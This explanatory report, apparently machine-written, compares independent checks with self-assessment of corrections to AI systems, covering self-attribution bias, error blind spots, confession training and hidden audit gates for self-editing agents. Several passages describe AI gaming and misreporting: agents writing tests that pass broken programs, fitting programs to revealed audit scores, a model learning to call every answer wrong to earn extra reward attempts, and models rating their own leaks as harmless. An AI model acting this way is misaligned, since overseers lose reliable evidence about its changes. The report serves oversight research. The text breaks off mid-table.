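# Independent checks on corrections to AI systems, compared with self-assessment

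## What counts as a correction and who can check it

Developers keep changing AI systems after release by retraining the weights, rewriting the instructions, repairing tools, editing stored memory or patching the surrounding code. A correction is a lasting change of this kind meant to remove a fault. Before it takes effect, someone or something has to judge whether the changed system is better than the one in use. That judgement can come from the system being corrected or from a check outside its control.

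The choice matters more now that software writes many of the corrections. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, describe a platform at Uniphore, the software company where both work. The platform maintains AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act in business systems. It reads the records of an agent's past conversations, proposes a change, submits it to an automatic verifier and, for some kinds of change, releases it with no person involved.

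### Lasting changes and second attempts at an answer

Wang and Qi treat an agent as four parts: model weights, a system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation), tool definitions, and skills (stored procedures). A correction changes at least one of these, or the agent's memory or code. Wang and Qi leave out fixes written by people, but this report includes them because a change needs checking no matter who wrote it.

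A change to an AI system counts as a correction, rather than a passing adjustment, if it lasts beyond the current task. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. An instruction to run the tests is a correction if the agent retains it and it changes every later task, but a reminder that affects only one submission is a passing adjustment.

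Much of the research on whether language models can judge themselves concerns a smaller kind of correction, in which a model revises a single answer. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) sorts such methods by the source of the feedback: the model's own criticism, outside information such as a code executor or a search engine, or special training. Early results for unaided self-criticism were poor on reasoning tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that whether it helps depends on the task. On logic puzzles where a model can easily check a solution against the stated conditions, a second look turned wrong answers into right ones in 3% to 32.5% of cases, depending on the model, and right answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1%. On the multiple-choice part of a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku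 4.5 changed 12.75% of answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

These findings show something about a model's ability to recognise an error in its answer to a single question. They apply only partly to corrections, because a correction affects every later task, including tasks unlike the one that prompted it. Wang and Qi installed three approved prompt edits, one at a time, in an airline service agent and ran it on 50 tasks. The edits changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond ordinary run-to-run variation. Across the three edits, 18 outcomes went from fail to pass and 20 from pass to fail, so the average score hardly changed. A judge who only reread the edited sentence could not have seen these effects.

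### One correction, from proposal to monitoring

The example throughout is an airline agent. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, includes a policy for such an agent: before any action that updates the booking database, it must list the details and obtain an explicit "yes". The policy gives some of these actions in brackets but leaves out cancellation, which also updates the database. Suppose the agent cancels bookings as soon as a customer mentions cancelling. Wang and Qi use this fault as an illustration, and the fix is to add the line "confirm before any cancellation" to the system prompt.

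**Proposal.** The proposer, which may be a person, a program or the agent itself, finds the fault in past conversations and writes the change. The agent with the change is the candidate, and the agent now in service is the incumbent. Pu and colleagues rightly count diagnosis as a separate stage, because a sensible change can address the wrong fault. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a test run in which an airline agent immediately cancelled somebody else's reservation without verifying who was asking. The simulated customer had instructions to confirm if the agent gave the details, so a confirmation step would probably not have prevented the cancellation. The agent needed an identity check, which a proposer that diagnosed a missing confirmation would not have added.

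**Evidence.** Next, a test shows how the candidate behaves, preferably on the same tasks as the incumbent. The choice of measure can determine the result before the test is run. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests airline agents on 50 cases held back from development. An agent passes a case if the booking database ends in exactly the right state and the customer has received every required fact. A language model also scores compliance with the airline's policy, but that score doesn't count towards the result. Suppose the correction is meant to make the agent ask customers to confirm before it cancels a booking. If a customer does want to cancel, the database ends in the same state whether or not the agent asks, so the candidate and the incumbent get the same mark even if only the candidate asks.

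**Decision.** At the gate, a validator applies a rule to the evidence. For the airline agent, the rule might be to accept the candidate if it solves at least as many tasks as the incumbent and never cancels without confirmation. Besides accepting or rejecting a change, Wang and Qi's platform can decline to decide and pass it to a person, for instance when nobody has measured how reliable the verifier is. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own code. The system treats unusually large gains as suspect and holds those changes for review.

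**Installation.** The new prompt replaces the old one, which a careful operator keeps for a rollback (a return to the earlier version). Installation can also begin before the change is approved. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), the agent writes a new rule for its own behaviour and the surrounding software decides whether the rule persists. The rule has to be in force during its trial so that its effect can be measured. At a working airline desk, a trial on live traffic would expose customers to the new prompt before anyone had approved it.

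Monitoring can catch faults that appear only in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging each change to an agent's stored skills, with its time and author, and rerunning a fixed set of tasks at intervals to detect drift. Monitoring limits the damage from a fault but does not undo it. For example, rolling back an agent's prompt does not restore a booking the agent has already cancelled.

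### Degrees of independence

Validators differ in how much they share with the system being corrected. From most shared to least, the validator may be the same model in the same conversation, the same model in a fresh conversation, a different model, a fixed program with hidden tests, a separate team, or an outside organisation.

A fresh conversation removes the context in which the model made its proposal. This matters because of self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write software patches and rate their correctness. They scored how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 chance. The score was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the model rated its patch in a later turn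 of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same response.

Other evidence for the fresh conversation is weaker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, each with five planted errors. On a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct, review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and review in the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) shows a clear gain only over a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%. Song wrote both papers alone and could not verify all the baseline records. The planted errors may also explain part of the contrast with Khullar and colleagues, because separate sessions had inserted the errors and so the model was not reviewing mistakes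 it had just made.

A model has the same weights, and therefore the same gaps in knowledge, in every conversation. Using a different model removes some of this overlap, but not all of it. Song found that two fresh sessions of one model shared about 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for sessions of different models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from three companies as judges and found that all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) report that the overlap in errors grows as models become more capable.

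A fixed program does not share a language model's training, and a well-written explanation of the change has no effect on it. If the tests are also hidden, the proposer cannot see or alter them or their scores, so it has less opportunity to fit the proposed version to them. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. It runs the proposed and current versions on hidden cases, blocks the proposed version if it does clearly worse, and returns only "accept" or "reject" to the agent. Such a check can still fail if the tests are badly written. *Infinity Machine* also keeps its graders out of the agent's reach, but two of the graders its operator wrote could be exploited for a full round of improvement before anyone fixed them.

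A separate team can avoid assumptions that the proposer and the test author share. People who see the airline fault as a missing confirmation will write tests about confirmation. Colleagues who had no part in the diagnosis might ask whether the agent has identified the caller. But those colleagues still have the same employer and release date. An outside organisation doesn't have these ties, so it provides what software engineers call organisational independence.

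Self-assessment and independent validation can't be separated at a single point in this order. Self-assessment covers judgement by the corrected system and by tests that it wrote or controls. Independent validation needs both evidence and a decision rule outside the system's control. Judgement by the same model in a fresh conversation is therefore still self-assessment, and so is judgement by a rival company's model that sees only the test results the airline agent chose to supply. An outside auditor who reruns the agent's own tests adds little independence. Pu and colleagues describe an intermediate case in which the evaluator changes along with the system, so a higher score may reflect a more lenient standard.

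### False acceptance and false rejection

A gate can let a harmful correction through (false acceptance) or block a good one (false rejection). Wang and Qi report real counts, but for single attempts at airline tasks, not for corrections. A database check, which they treated as correct in nearly every case, passed 38 of 80 attempts and failed 42. They then had a language model judge the same attempts. The two right-hand columns show validators that ignore the evidence.

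| Attempts | Language-model judge | Accepts everything | Rejects everything |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good, accepted | 30 | 38 | 0 |
| Good, rejected (false rejection) | 8 | 0 | 38 |
| Bad, accepted (false acceptance) | 4 | 42 | 0 |
| Bad, rejected | 38 | 0 | 42 |

A verifier that rejects every attempt would be useless for checking corrections, because no improvement would ever be deployed. It would add no new harm, but the airline agent would go on cancelling bookings without asking. Yet this verifier would make no false acceptances and would give the right verdict on 42 of 80 attempts, or 52.5%, against 85% for the judge. Wang and Qi therefore measure a verifier by its correlation with the trusted check. Perfect agreement scores 1 and any constant verdict scores 0; the judge scored 0.70.

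Even that figure is uncertain, because all four false acceptances came from a single task that the agent attempted four times, and the eight false rejections came from two tasks. The judge's raw false-acceptance rate is 4 in 42, or about 10%, but counting by task, Wang and Qi put the plausible upper limit near 37%. They estimate that it would take about 59 separate bad tasks without a single false acceptance to show that the judge wrongly accepts no more than 5% of bad cases.

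Guo and colleagues prove a limit for gates that use only evidence visible to the agent. Let D be the largest difference in probability that harmful and harmless candidates give to any observable event. It is 0 when the visible evidence looks the same for both and 1 when it separates them completely. Then:

probability of false rejection + probability of false acceptance ≥ 1 − D

When D is 0.2, the two probabilities add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or higher whatever rule the gate applies. For example, if the airline agent's own tests contain no customer who answers "no", a candidate that asks and then cancels regardless will produce much the same results as one that asks and obeys. Reading those results more carefully will not distinguish the two. The limit matters little where the visible evidence is already good.

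### The case for each side

Self-assessment takes few resources. Khullar and colleagues note that a follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse computation the model has already done, whereas somebody has to build a hidden test and keep it secret. The system may also have the best view of its own workings, including steps that never appear in its output. The results of Stav and colleagues give some support to self-assessment where a model can check its work against explicit conditions. The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, is a theoretical ideal of self-assessment.

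The objection is that the system being corrected is judging its own correction. If the airline agent cancelled bookings because it did not treat confirmation as necessary, its tests for the new line may rest on the same misunderstanding, and it will then judge both the change and the tests to be sound. Guo and colleagues make this point about any agent that writes its own tests. Their design still lets the agent use its tests to find bugs and prepare the next proposal, but it cannot install a change based on those tests alone.

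## How well a model judges its own corrections

A model can judge its own corrections only if it can tell its own good work from its bad work. Researchers have mostly measured this ability on single answers and pieces of code, where a test can show whether the model judged correctly. Only a few have asked a model about a lasting change to itself.

### Revising answers without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could improve their reasoning without outside help. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered the question again with the review attached, for up to two rounds of review. On grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on the same problems, but on multiple-choice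 questions about everyday knowledge, its score fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after a single review.

Most of the models answered samples of 200 questions, so a drop of one or two points could be chance, but the larger losses could not. The accuracy of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on the maths problems after it reviewed its answers twice. Huang and colleagues also tested three wordings of the review request on Llama-2 and GPT-4-Turbo. The wording changed the size of the loss but never produced a gain.

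Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, but Huang and colleagues found that some of those studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The experimenter ended the process if an answer was already right, so the model could revise only its wrong answers. Under this rule GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the maths problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on the everyday-knowledge questions. Part of the second gain takes no skill, because another guess at a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right. The model's revisions raised its score with this rule and lowered it without the rule, because GPT-3.5 could often produce a better answer but could not reliably tell whether it needed one.

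Other apparent gains came from unequal instructions. In one writing task, the revision request stated requirements that the first request had left vague. When Huang and colleagues stated them clearly in the first request, the first attempt scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. A test of a correction can go wrong in the same way if the corrected system gets a hint that the original did not.

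Having copies of one model criticise each other did not help either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and solved 83.0% of the maths problems. Taking a majority vote over nine separate answers solved 88.2%.

### What training has changed

Huang and colleagues only prompted their models. Later groups trained models to check their own answers using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve a maths problem, judge its solution, and try again only if it judged the solution wrong. During training, a program with the correct answers rewarded both good solutions and good verdicts. In use, the model had only its own verdict to determine whether it should try again. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters,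 recognised 14.3% of its wrong answers as wrong before training and 76.4% afterwards.

Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained a model without using the correct answers. The model answers each question many times, and training treats the most common answer as if it were right. Used alone, this method leads to what they call the consensus trap. Training rewards answers that match the most common one, so the model's answers become more alike, and when the most common answer is wrong, the error becomes more common. In an existing method of this kind, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80% during training. To avoid the trap, Pan and colleagues have the same model judge its most common answer, and they keep a question for training only if more than half of the verdicts are favourable. The model learns to judge by comparing its most common answers with its least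 common ones.

Both groups report that the share of correct verdicts rose steeply. Part of that rise is weak evidence that the model judges better, because a validator that accepts every answer also scores well when most answers are right. The last column below shows what such a validator would have scored, which is the share of the trained model's first answers that were right. All figures are percentages on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

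| Training method | Model | Correct verdicts before | Correct verdicts after | Accepting every answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 | 81.7 | 62.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 47.5 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 55.8 | 81.2 | 69.0 |
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 77.2 | 55.9 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.0 | 86.5 | 76.8 |

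The two trained 7B models beat blanket acceptance by about ten points, which shows a real ability, but a much smaller one than the rise from 47.5% to 90.7% suggests. This ability also improved final answers only slightly. When the model that Jiang and colleagues trained acted on its own verdicts, its MATH500 score rose from 80.3% to 82.3%.

The ability carried over poorly to other subjects. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions unlike the training problems, the three models that Pan and colleagues trained correctly judged whether their own answers were right in 55.2% to 58.4% of cases. About two-thirds of those answers were wrong, so a validator that rejected everything would have scored between 64% and 68%. The models' verdicts may still have been somewhat informative, since acting on them raised the models' scores by at most one point. This weakness matters because corrections usually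 concern tasks that the model handles badly and that nobody has trained it to judge.

A model does not reliably learn to check solutions by learning to produce them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5 at each of three sizes, rewarding one for correct answers and the other for correct verdicts on its own answers. They then had both versions judge another model's solutions. Training on verdicts improved the accuracy of these judgments by 16.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 5.9 at 3 billion and 5.0 at 7 billion. Training on answers changed it by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4. The gap had nearly closed at the largest size, and the researchers tested only mathematics and no larger models, so the result may not hold for leading models.

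Models trained to give verdicts also solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them, even though their training did not directly reward solving. Their average scores were 21.7% against 20.2%, 29.5% against 28.5%, and 38.4% against 38.9%. The largest model trained to give verdicts used about a quarter as much text as its counterpart.

The choice of reward can also ruin a model's judgement. When Jiang and colleagues let the reward for a later attempt count towards the earlier verdict, the model learned to call every answer wrong, because that verdict gave it another attempt at a reward. By the same logic, rewarding an agent for each correction it installs would push it towards accepting corrections.

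### Self-attribution bias

While these experiments tested whether a model's verdicts were right, Khullar and colleagues tested whether a verdict changes when only the work's place in the conversation changes. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the three arrangements described earlier: a fresh conversation, a later turn of the same conversation ("previous turn") and the response that contains the work ("same turn").

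For the correctness test, Khullar and colleagues chose faults in real software projects that a weaker model had failed to fix, so that plausible but broken patches would be common. They ran each project's own tests to find out which patches worked. The scores reported earlier, from 0.99 in a fresh conversation down to 0.89 for the same turn, are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with a tie counting as half. At 0.99, the ratings put such a pair in the wrong order about once in 100 times, and at 0.89, about 11 times in 100.

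AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. If a model added one point to its rating of every patch it wrote, the AUROC would stay the same, although more patches would clear a fixed pass mark. The fall to 0.89 therefore means that the bias was uneven: the models raised their ratings more for broken patches, where a validator most needs to be strict, than for working ones.

In a second test, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, written as if by a project maintainer, that asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied, so every approval was a mistake. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

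The models also handled email and other computer tasks, including a simulation in which an assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. The bias appeared in all ten models, but not in every combination of model and task.

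In a fresh conversation, telling the models who wrote a patch had almost no effect on their ratings. Average ratings of unsafe patches typically differed by less than half a point out of ten among prompts that named the model itself as the author, named another model, or did not mention an author. The bias appears when the layout of the conversation makes the action look like something the model has just done. So a developer who moves the review to a fresh conversation does not also have to hide who wrote the change.

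More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its code, and the bias weakened with longer reasoning only in some cases. They suggest that long reasoning may make the exchange look less like the one in which the model wrote the code.

### Why ordinary tests miss the bias

To test whether a model is a good judge, a developer will usually collect a fixed set of examples, many written by people or other models, and compare the model's ratings with known results. Khullar and colleagues found that such a test can miss a model's bias toward its own work, even if the examples are placed in the model's own turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches that GPT-5 had written, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn arrangements. Across pairs of models, ratings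 were inflated mostly when the same model was both author and judge. On one set of essays that the models had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the text appeared as their own.

The error then carries over into the pass mark for accepting patches. Suppose broken patches average 4 out of 10 in such a test and working ones average 8, and the developer sets the pass mark at 6. If the model later rates its own broken patches 6 or 7, they will pass, and the developer will have had no warning from the test. To measure the bias, the developer has to have the model write the patches, then rate them both in the same conversation and in a fresh one.

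Khullar and colleagues used simple tasks and prompts, and they did not study long sessions in which an agent takes many steps and earlier text is shortened to save space. They saw few cases in which a model did something seriously harmful on its own. Only the correctness test had an independent record of which actions were good, so in the other tests they could show that the ratings changed, but not always which rating was more accurate. The patches they studied were to ordinary software. An agent that edits its own code is in a similar position, but the bias may not be the same size there.

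### The blind spot for errors in a model's own text

Besides overrating its own work, a model sometimes passes over an error that it would fix for someone else. Tsui (2025) measured this in *Self-Correction Bench* by placing identical errors in the model's own turn and in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is the sum of 1 and 1, and the supplied answer is 3. When the wrong answer was in its own turn, the model stopped without correcting it, but when the answer was in the user's message, the model explained that the sum was 2.

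Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (right final answers with the error in the model's turn ÷ right final answers with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own turn, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, on tests that ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allow this kind of test.

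Because the errors are identical, a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference. Tsui points to the training data instead. The typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a change of mind in five ordinary training sets, but 30 and 170 of them in two sets written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those reasoning sets cut its blind spot by 76.0%. The tests were mathematical but almost none of the examples were, so the model seems to have learned a habit of reconsidering rather than more mathematics.

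Tsui also found part of the mechanism inside two small models. Their internal activity differed consistently depending on whether the error was in the user's turn or their own, and when Tsui shifted that activity towards the pattern for a user's error, the models fixed more errors in their own turns. Adding the word "Wait" after the error was simpler and cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. It seems to work differently, because it hardly moved the activity in the same direction. However, every test item contains an error, so the tests do not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer. The losses that Huang and colleagues recorded came largely from such changes.

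Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model begin a solution, had another model plant an error in it, and let the first model continue as if the error were its own. R1, a large reasoning model from DeepSeek, solved 96.4% of grade-school problems normally and 89.3% after such an error. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters lost 78.1 points on average. QwQ, a smaller reasoning model, recovered in 66.4% of cases when it had written the beginning itself and in 24.0% when another model had, so its rechecking depended partly on the style of the text. Silver and colleagues caution that planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones.

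The results for reasoning models need not conflict with the finding of Khullar and colleagues that more reasoning does not reliably reduce bias, because the experiments measure different things. Tsui, like Silver and colleagues, tested whether a model recovers from someone else's error while it is still working towards an answer. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished actions they had chosen themselves, and found the bias much weaker for work from elsewhere. A reasoning model may therefore notice an error while drafting a correction and still rate the finished correction too highly.

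Tsui's figure of 64.5% also does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in use. To estimate that, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least those errors in their own output. They may have missed the rest because of some form of the same blind spot or because they lacked the knowledge, and the experiment does not show which.

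### Confessions and reports of learned changes

A model may have the best access to its own workings, so some researchers train models to report on themselves and leave decisions about corrections to someone else.

OpenAI's "confessions" method trains a model to be honest by having it confess to what it did. Khullar and colleagues mention it as one of the methods that present the behavior under review as the model's own. Presenting behavior this way produced self-attribution bias in their tests. Rewarding honesty might counteract the bias, but their experiments, which measured ordinary ratings, do not settle this.

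*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes an example of this general kind of training. In each training example, the model answers a factual question and then, in a second turn, says whether its answer was true. In one example, the model must give the term for the death of cells from injury or disease. It learns to confirm that it told the truth if it answered "necrosis", and to admit that it did not if it answered "apoptosis", which is wrong. Some versions of the training add an instruction to always insist that the first answer was correct, and the model learns to admit the falsehood anyway.

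Training like this addresses concealment. The person who prepares the examples knows which answers are false, and the model learns to admit it. A model that has made an honest mistake doesn't know there is anything to admit. If the airline agent cancels bookings because it misreads the policy as allowing that, it can sincerely report that it followed the policy. A confession is more useful when the agent has knowingly taken a shortcut, such as weakening a test so that its correction would pass.

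Other researchers ask whether a model can describe a change to its own weights. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the problem. Let θ₀ be the weights of the original model and τ the difference that further training makes. The changed model has weights

θ = θ₀ + τ

and should answer questions about what τ has changed in its behaviour. If the further training was a correction, then τ is that correction, and a truthful answer would tell a validator what the correction did, including anything its proposer did not intend.

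Researchers train for this ability with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the changed model. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made many artificial weight changes with known effects and trained an adapter to describe them. The adapter also worked on changes that were not in its training data in two trial settings, one in which models reported hidden behaviours and one in which they summarised recently gained knowledge.

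*Introspection Adapters* (2026) uses a similar procedure. The researchers give many copies of a model a different known behaviour each, then train one adapter on all the copies so that each copy describes its own behaviour. A further stage aims to reduce false reports. The researchers use the adapter to generate descriptions of copies left out of the first stage, another language model scores each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy, and training favours the accurate ones. The researchers also pair each true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours to train the model to prefer the true one.

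False reports remain a problem. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) introduces a method that also uses the model's training data, and compares it with the earlier adapters on seven planted behaviours, such as giving false answers under a narrow condition. The earlier adapters missed some behaviours entirely and instead consistently reported others that the models did not have. The new method detected all seven and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It worked even where a model had become harmful in ways that its training data alone did not predict.

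This last result is the most useful one for checking corrections. Suppose an airline retrains its agent on conversations in which staff confirm each cancellation, and the agent also learns to demand confirmation before it answers simple questions. Someone reading the training data might not expect that, and a test about cancellations would not reveal it. A tester could learn where to look from the model's own report. But the result covers only seven behaviours, researchers planted all of them, and Kutsyk and Zieliński were testing their own method against a rival. These methods also work only on changes in weights. If the correction is a new line in the prompt or a repaired tool, τ is zero and the adapter has nothing to describe.

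The reports are only partly self-assessment, because outsiders train the adapter on changes whose effects they know. But the evidence still comes from the corrected model, so a gate that relied on it alone could block a good correction over a reported behaviour that does not exist, or accept a bad one because the report omitted the problem. A validator can safely use a report to decide what to test, since running the model will show whether the behaviour is there.

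### What a fresh conversation repairs

Reviewing a correction in a fresh conversation removes the cue that causes self-attribution bias. Tsui's results also support this step, since they show that models fix errors in a user's message that they leave uncorrected in their own turn. An operator with only one model should therefore at least copy the proposed correction into a new conversation and present it as coming from the user.

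Starting a new conversation doesn't give the model any new knowledge, so how much an operator gains from it depends on whether the model can recognise the fault at all. Tsui found that about nine in ten natural errors went uncaught even when they appeared in a user's message. Khullar and colleagues got far better results from fresh conversations, but they mostly used stronger models, asked directly for a rating and supplied the relevant files.

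A model may also still favour its own writing somewhat after the text is moved. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models preferred text that was predictable to them, and a model's own writing is predictable to it wherever it appears. They distinguish that preference from self-attribution bias, which they measured by holding the text constant.

If the agent writes the summary of its correction for the new conversation, the summary can repeat the agent's mistaken diagnosis and leave out cases that count against it. The operator should instead supply the original records, the exact change, and test results for both the corrected version and the one in use. The verdict still depends on the quality of those tests, which the agent may have written.

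## Tests the system writes and tests it cannot see

Guo and colleagues studied how far an operator can trust tests that the corrected agent wrote. They let agents rewrite a program and its tests together, and used a hidden evaluation to measure how well the program worked.

### An agent that edits its program and its tests

The programs played five Atari video games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. The language model started with a weak control program and a first set of tests, and revised both over ten rounds. Its weights stayed the same, so every correction was a change to code. In each round, the model saw the current program, the results of its own tests and whether its last change had gone through.

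The hidden evaluation averaged the final program's score over 30 full games. It also altered the games slightly, for example by sometimes repeating the program's previous move instead of making its chosen one. The agents could not observe these changes, so part of any gap comes from conditions they could not test for. An airline agent faces the same difficulty when its real customers behave differently from those in its tests.

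Seven models worked on all five games with no gate, so every change took effect. In all 35 pairs of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, but 15 of the 35 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5 gave its Seaquest program a perfect score, but the program earned 0 points in the hidden evaluation, where random play earns 68.4. Six of the 15 programs played Pong, where random play averages −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21, so they were only slightly worse than random. Those six lost every point but scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on their agents' tests.

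Some agents never found a useful program, and a gate could not have supplied one. Others found a good program and then overwrote it. In one run on Breakout, a game where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Throughout the run, its program passed nearly 100% of the tests the agent had written.

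### The hidden audit, line by line

To stop agents from overwriting good programs, Guo and colleagues added a gate that they call SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The software surrounding the agent carries out these steps in each round:

1. Check that the candidate is valid. If it is not, keep the incumbent.
2. Run the agent's own tests and log the score for later analysis. This score does not affect the decision.
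3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on hidden games and average the scores of each. Call the incumbent's average b and the candidate's c.
4. Set the slack δ, which is the largest loss the gate will tolerate: δ = max(δ_min, ρ|b|). Here ρ is a fixed fraction and δ_min a fixed minimum.
5. Accept the candidate if c ≥ b − δ. Otherwise restore the old program and the old tests.
6. Return "accept" or "reject" to the agent, and nothing else.

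Suppose the slack is 10% of the incumbent's score, with a minimum of 0.5. If the incumbent scores 12.7, the slack is 1.27, so a candidate needs at least 11.43 to pass. A candidate that scores 14.2 passes and becomes the new incumbent. The slack is then 1.42 and the pass mark is 12.78. A candidate that scores 8.0 would fail, but one that scores 13.0 would pass even though it scored less than the incumbent. The slack keeps the gate from blocking harmless changes because of chance variation in scores, but small losses can add up over many approvals.

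The formula uses the absolute value of b because Pong scores can be negative. If the incumbent scores −16, the slack is 1.6 and the pass mark is −17.6. The fixed minimum leaves some slack when the score is close to zero.

When the gate rejects a candidate, it restores the old tests as well as the old program. The candidate's tests may share its mistake, and the agent would otherwise use them to plan its next change. The hidden games in the audit differ from those in the final evaluation, since with the same games a high final score might only show that the gate had selected programs suited to them.

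### Results on Breakout

The table gives final Breakout scores in the hidden evaluation. Each figure is the average of three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's own tests | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
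| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models scored higher on average with the hidden audit than with no gate. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, close to the human reference score of 30.5. But three runs is a small sample, and some models' scores varied widely between runs. Doubao's best and worst runs with the hidden audit were 52 points apart, so the worst scored below 18, which is less than Doubao's average with no gate.

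In the last column, the gate also revealed the audit's scores after a rejection. Doubao's average fell from 35.1 to 12.7 and GPT-5.5's from 15.2 to 8.3, while DeepSeek's did not change. An agent that sees the scores can start fitting its program to the audit, which would explain the losses, but the ranges are too wide to show how large this effect is. Hiding the scores did not appear to lower any model's average.

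Guo and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the agents' own tests. One rule prevented agents from weakening a test, and the other required each new program to beat a trivial program. With either rule, four of the six models did worse than with no protection. An agent can obey the first rule by adding harder tests of situations that rarely occur in the game. The second rule is too weak, because a program can beat a trivial program and still be much worse than the incumbent.

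### Keeping the old version and using outside evidence

SEAL both uses outside evidence and keeps the old version when a candidate fails. Either could explain its success, and the agents in the first experiment did not all propose the same number of changes. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison on Breakout, with four models and equal numbers of proposals. The averages were:

| Condition | Best score reached | Final score | Loss from best to final | Rejections |
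|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No gate | 14.6 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
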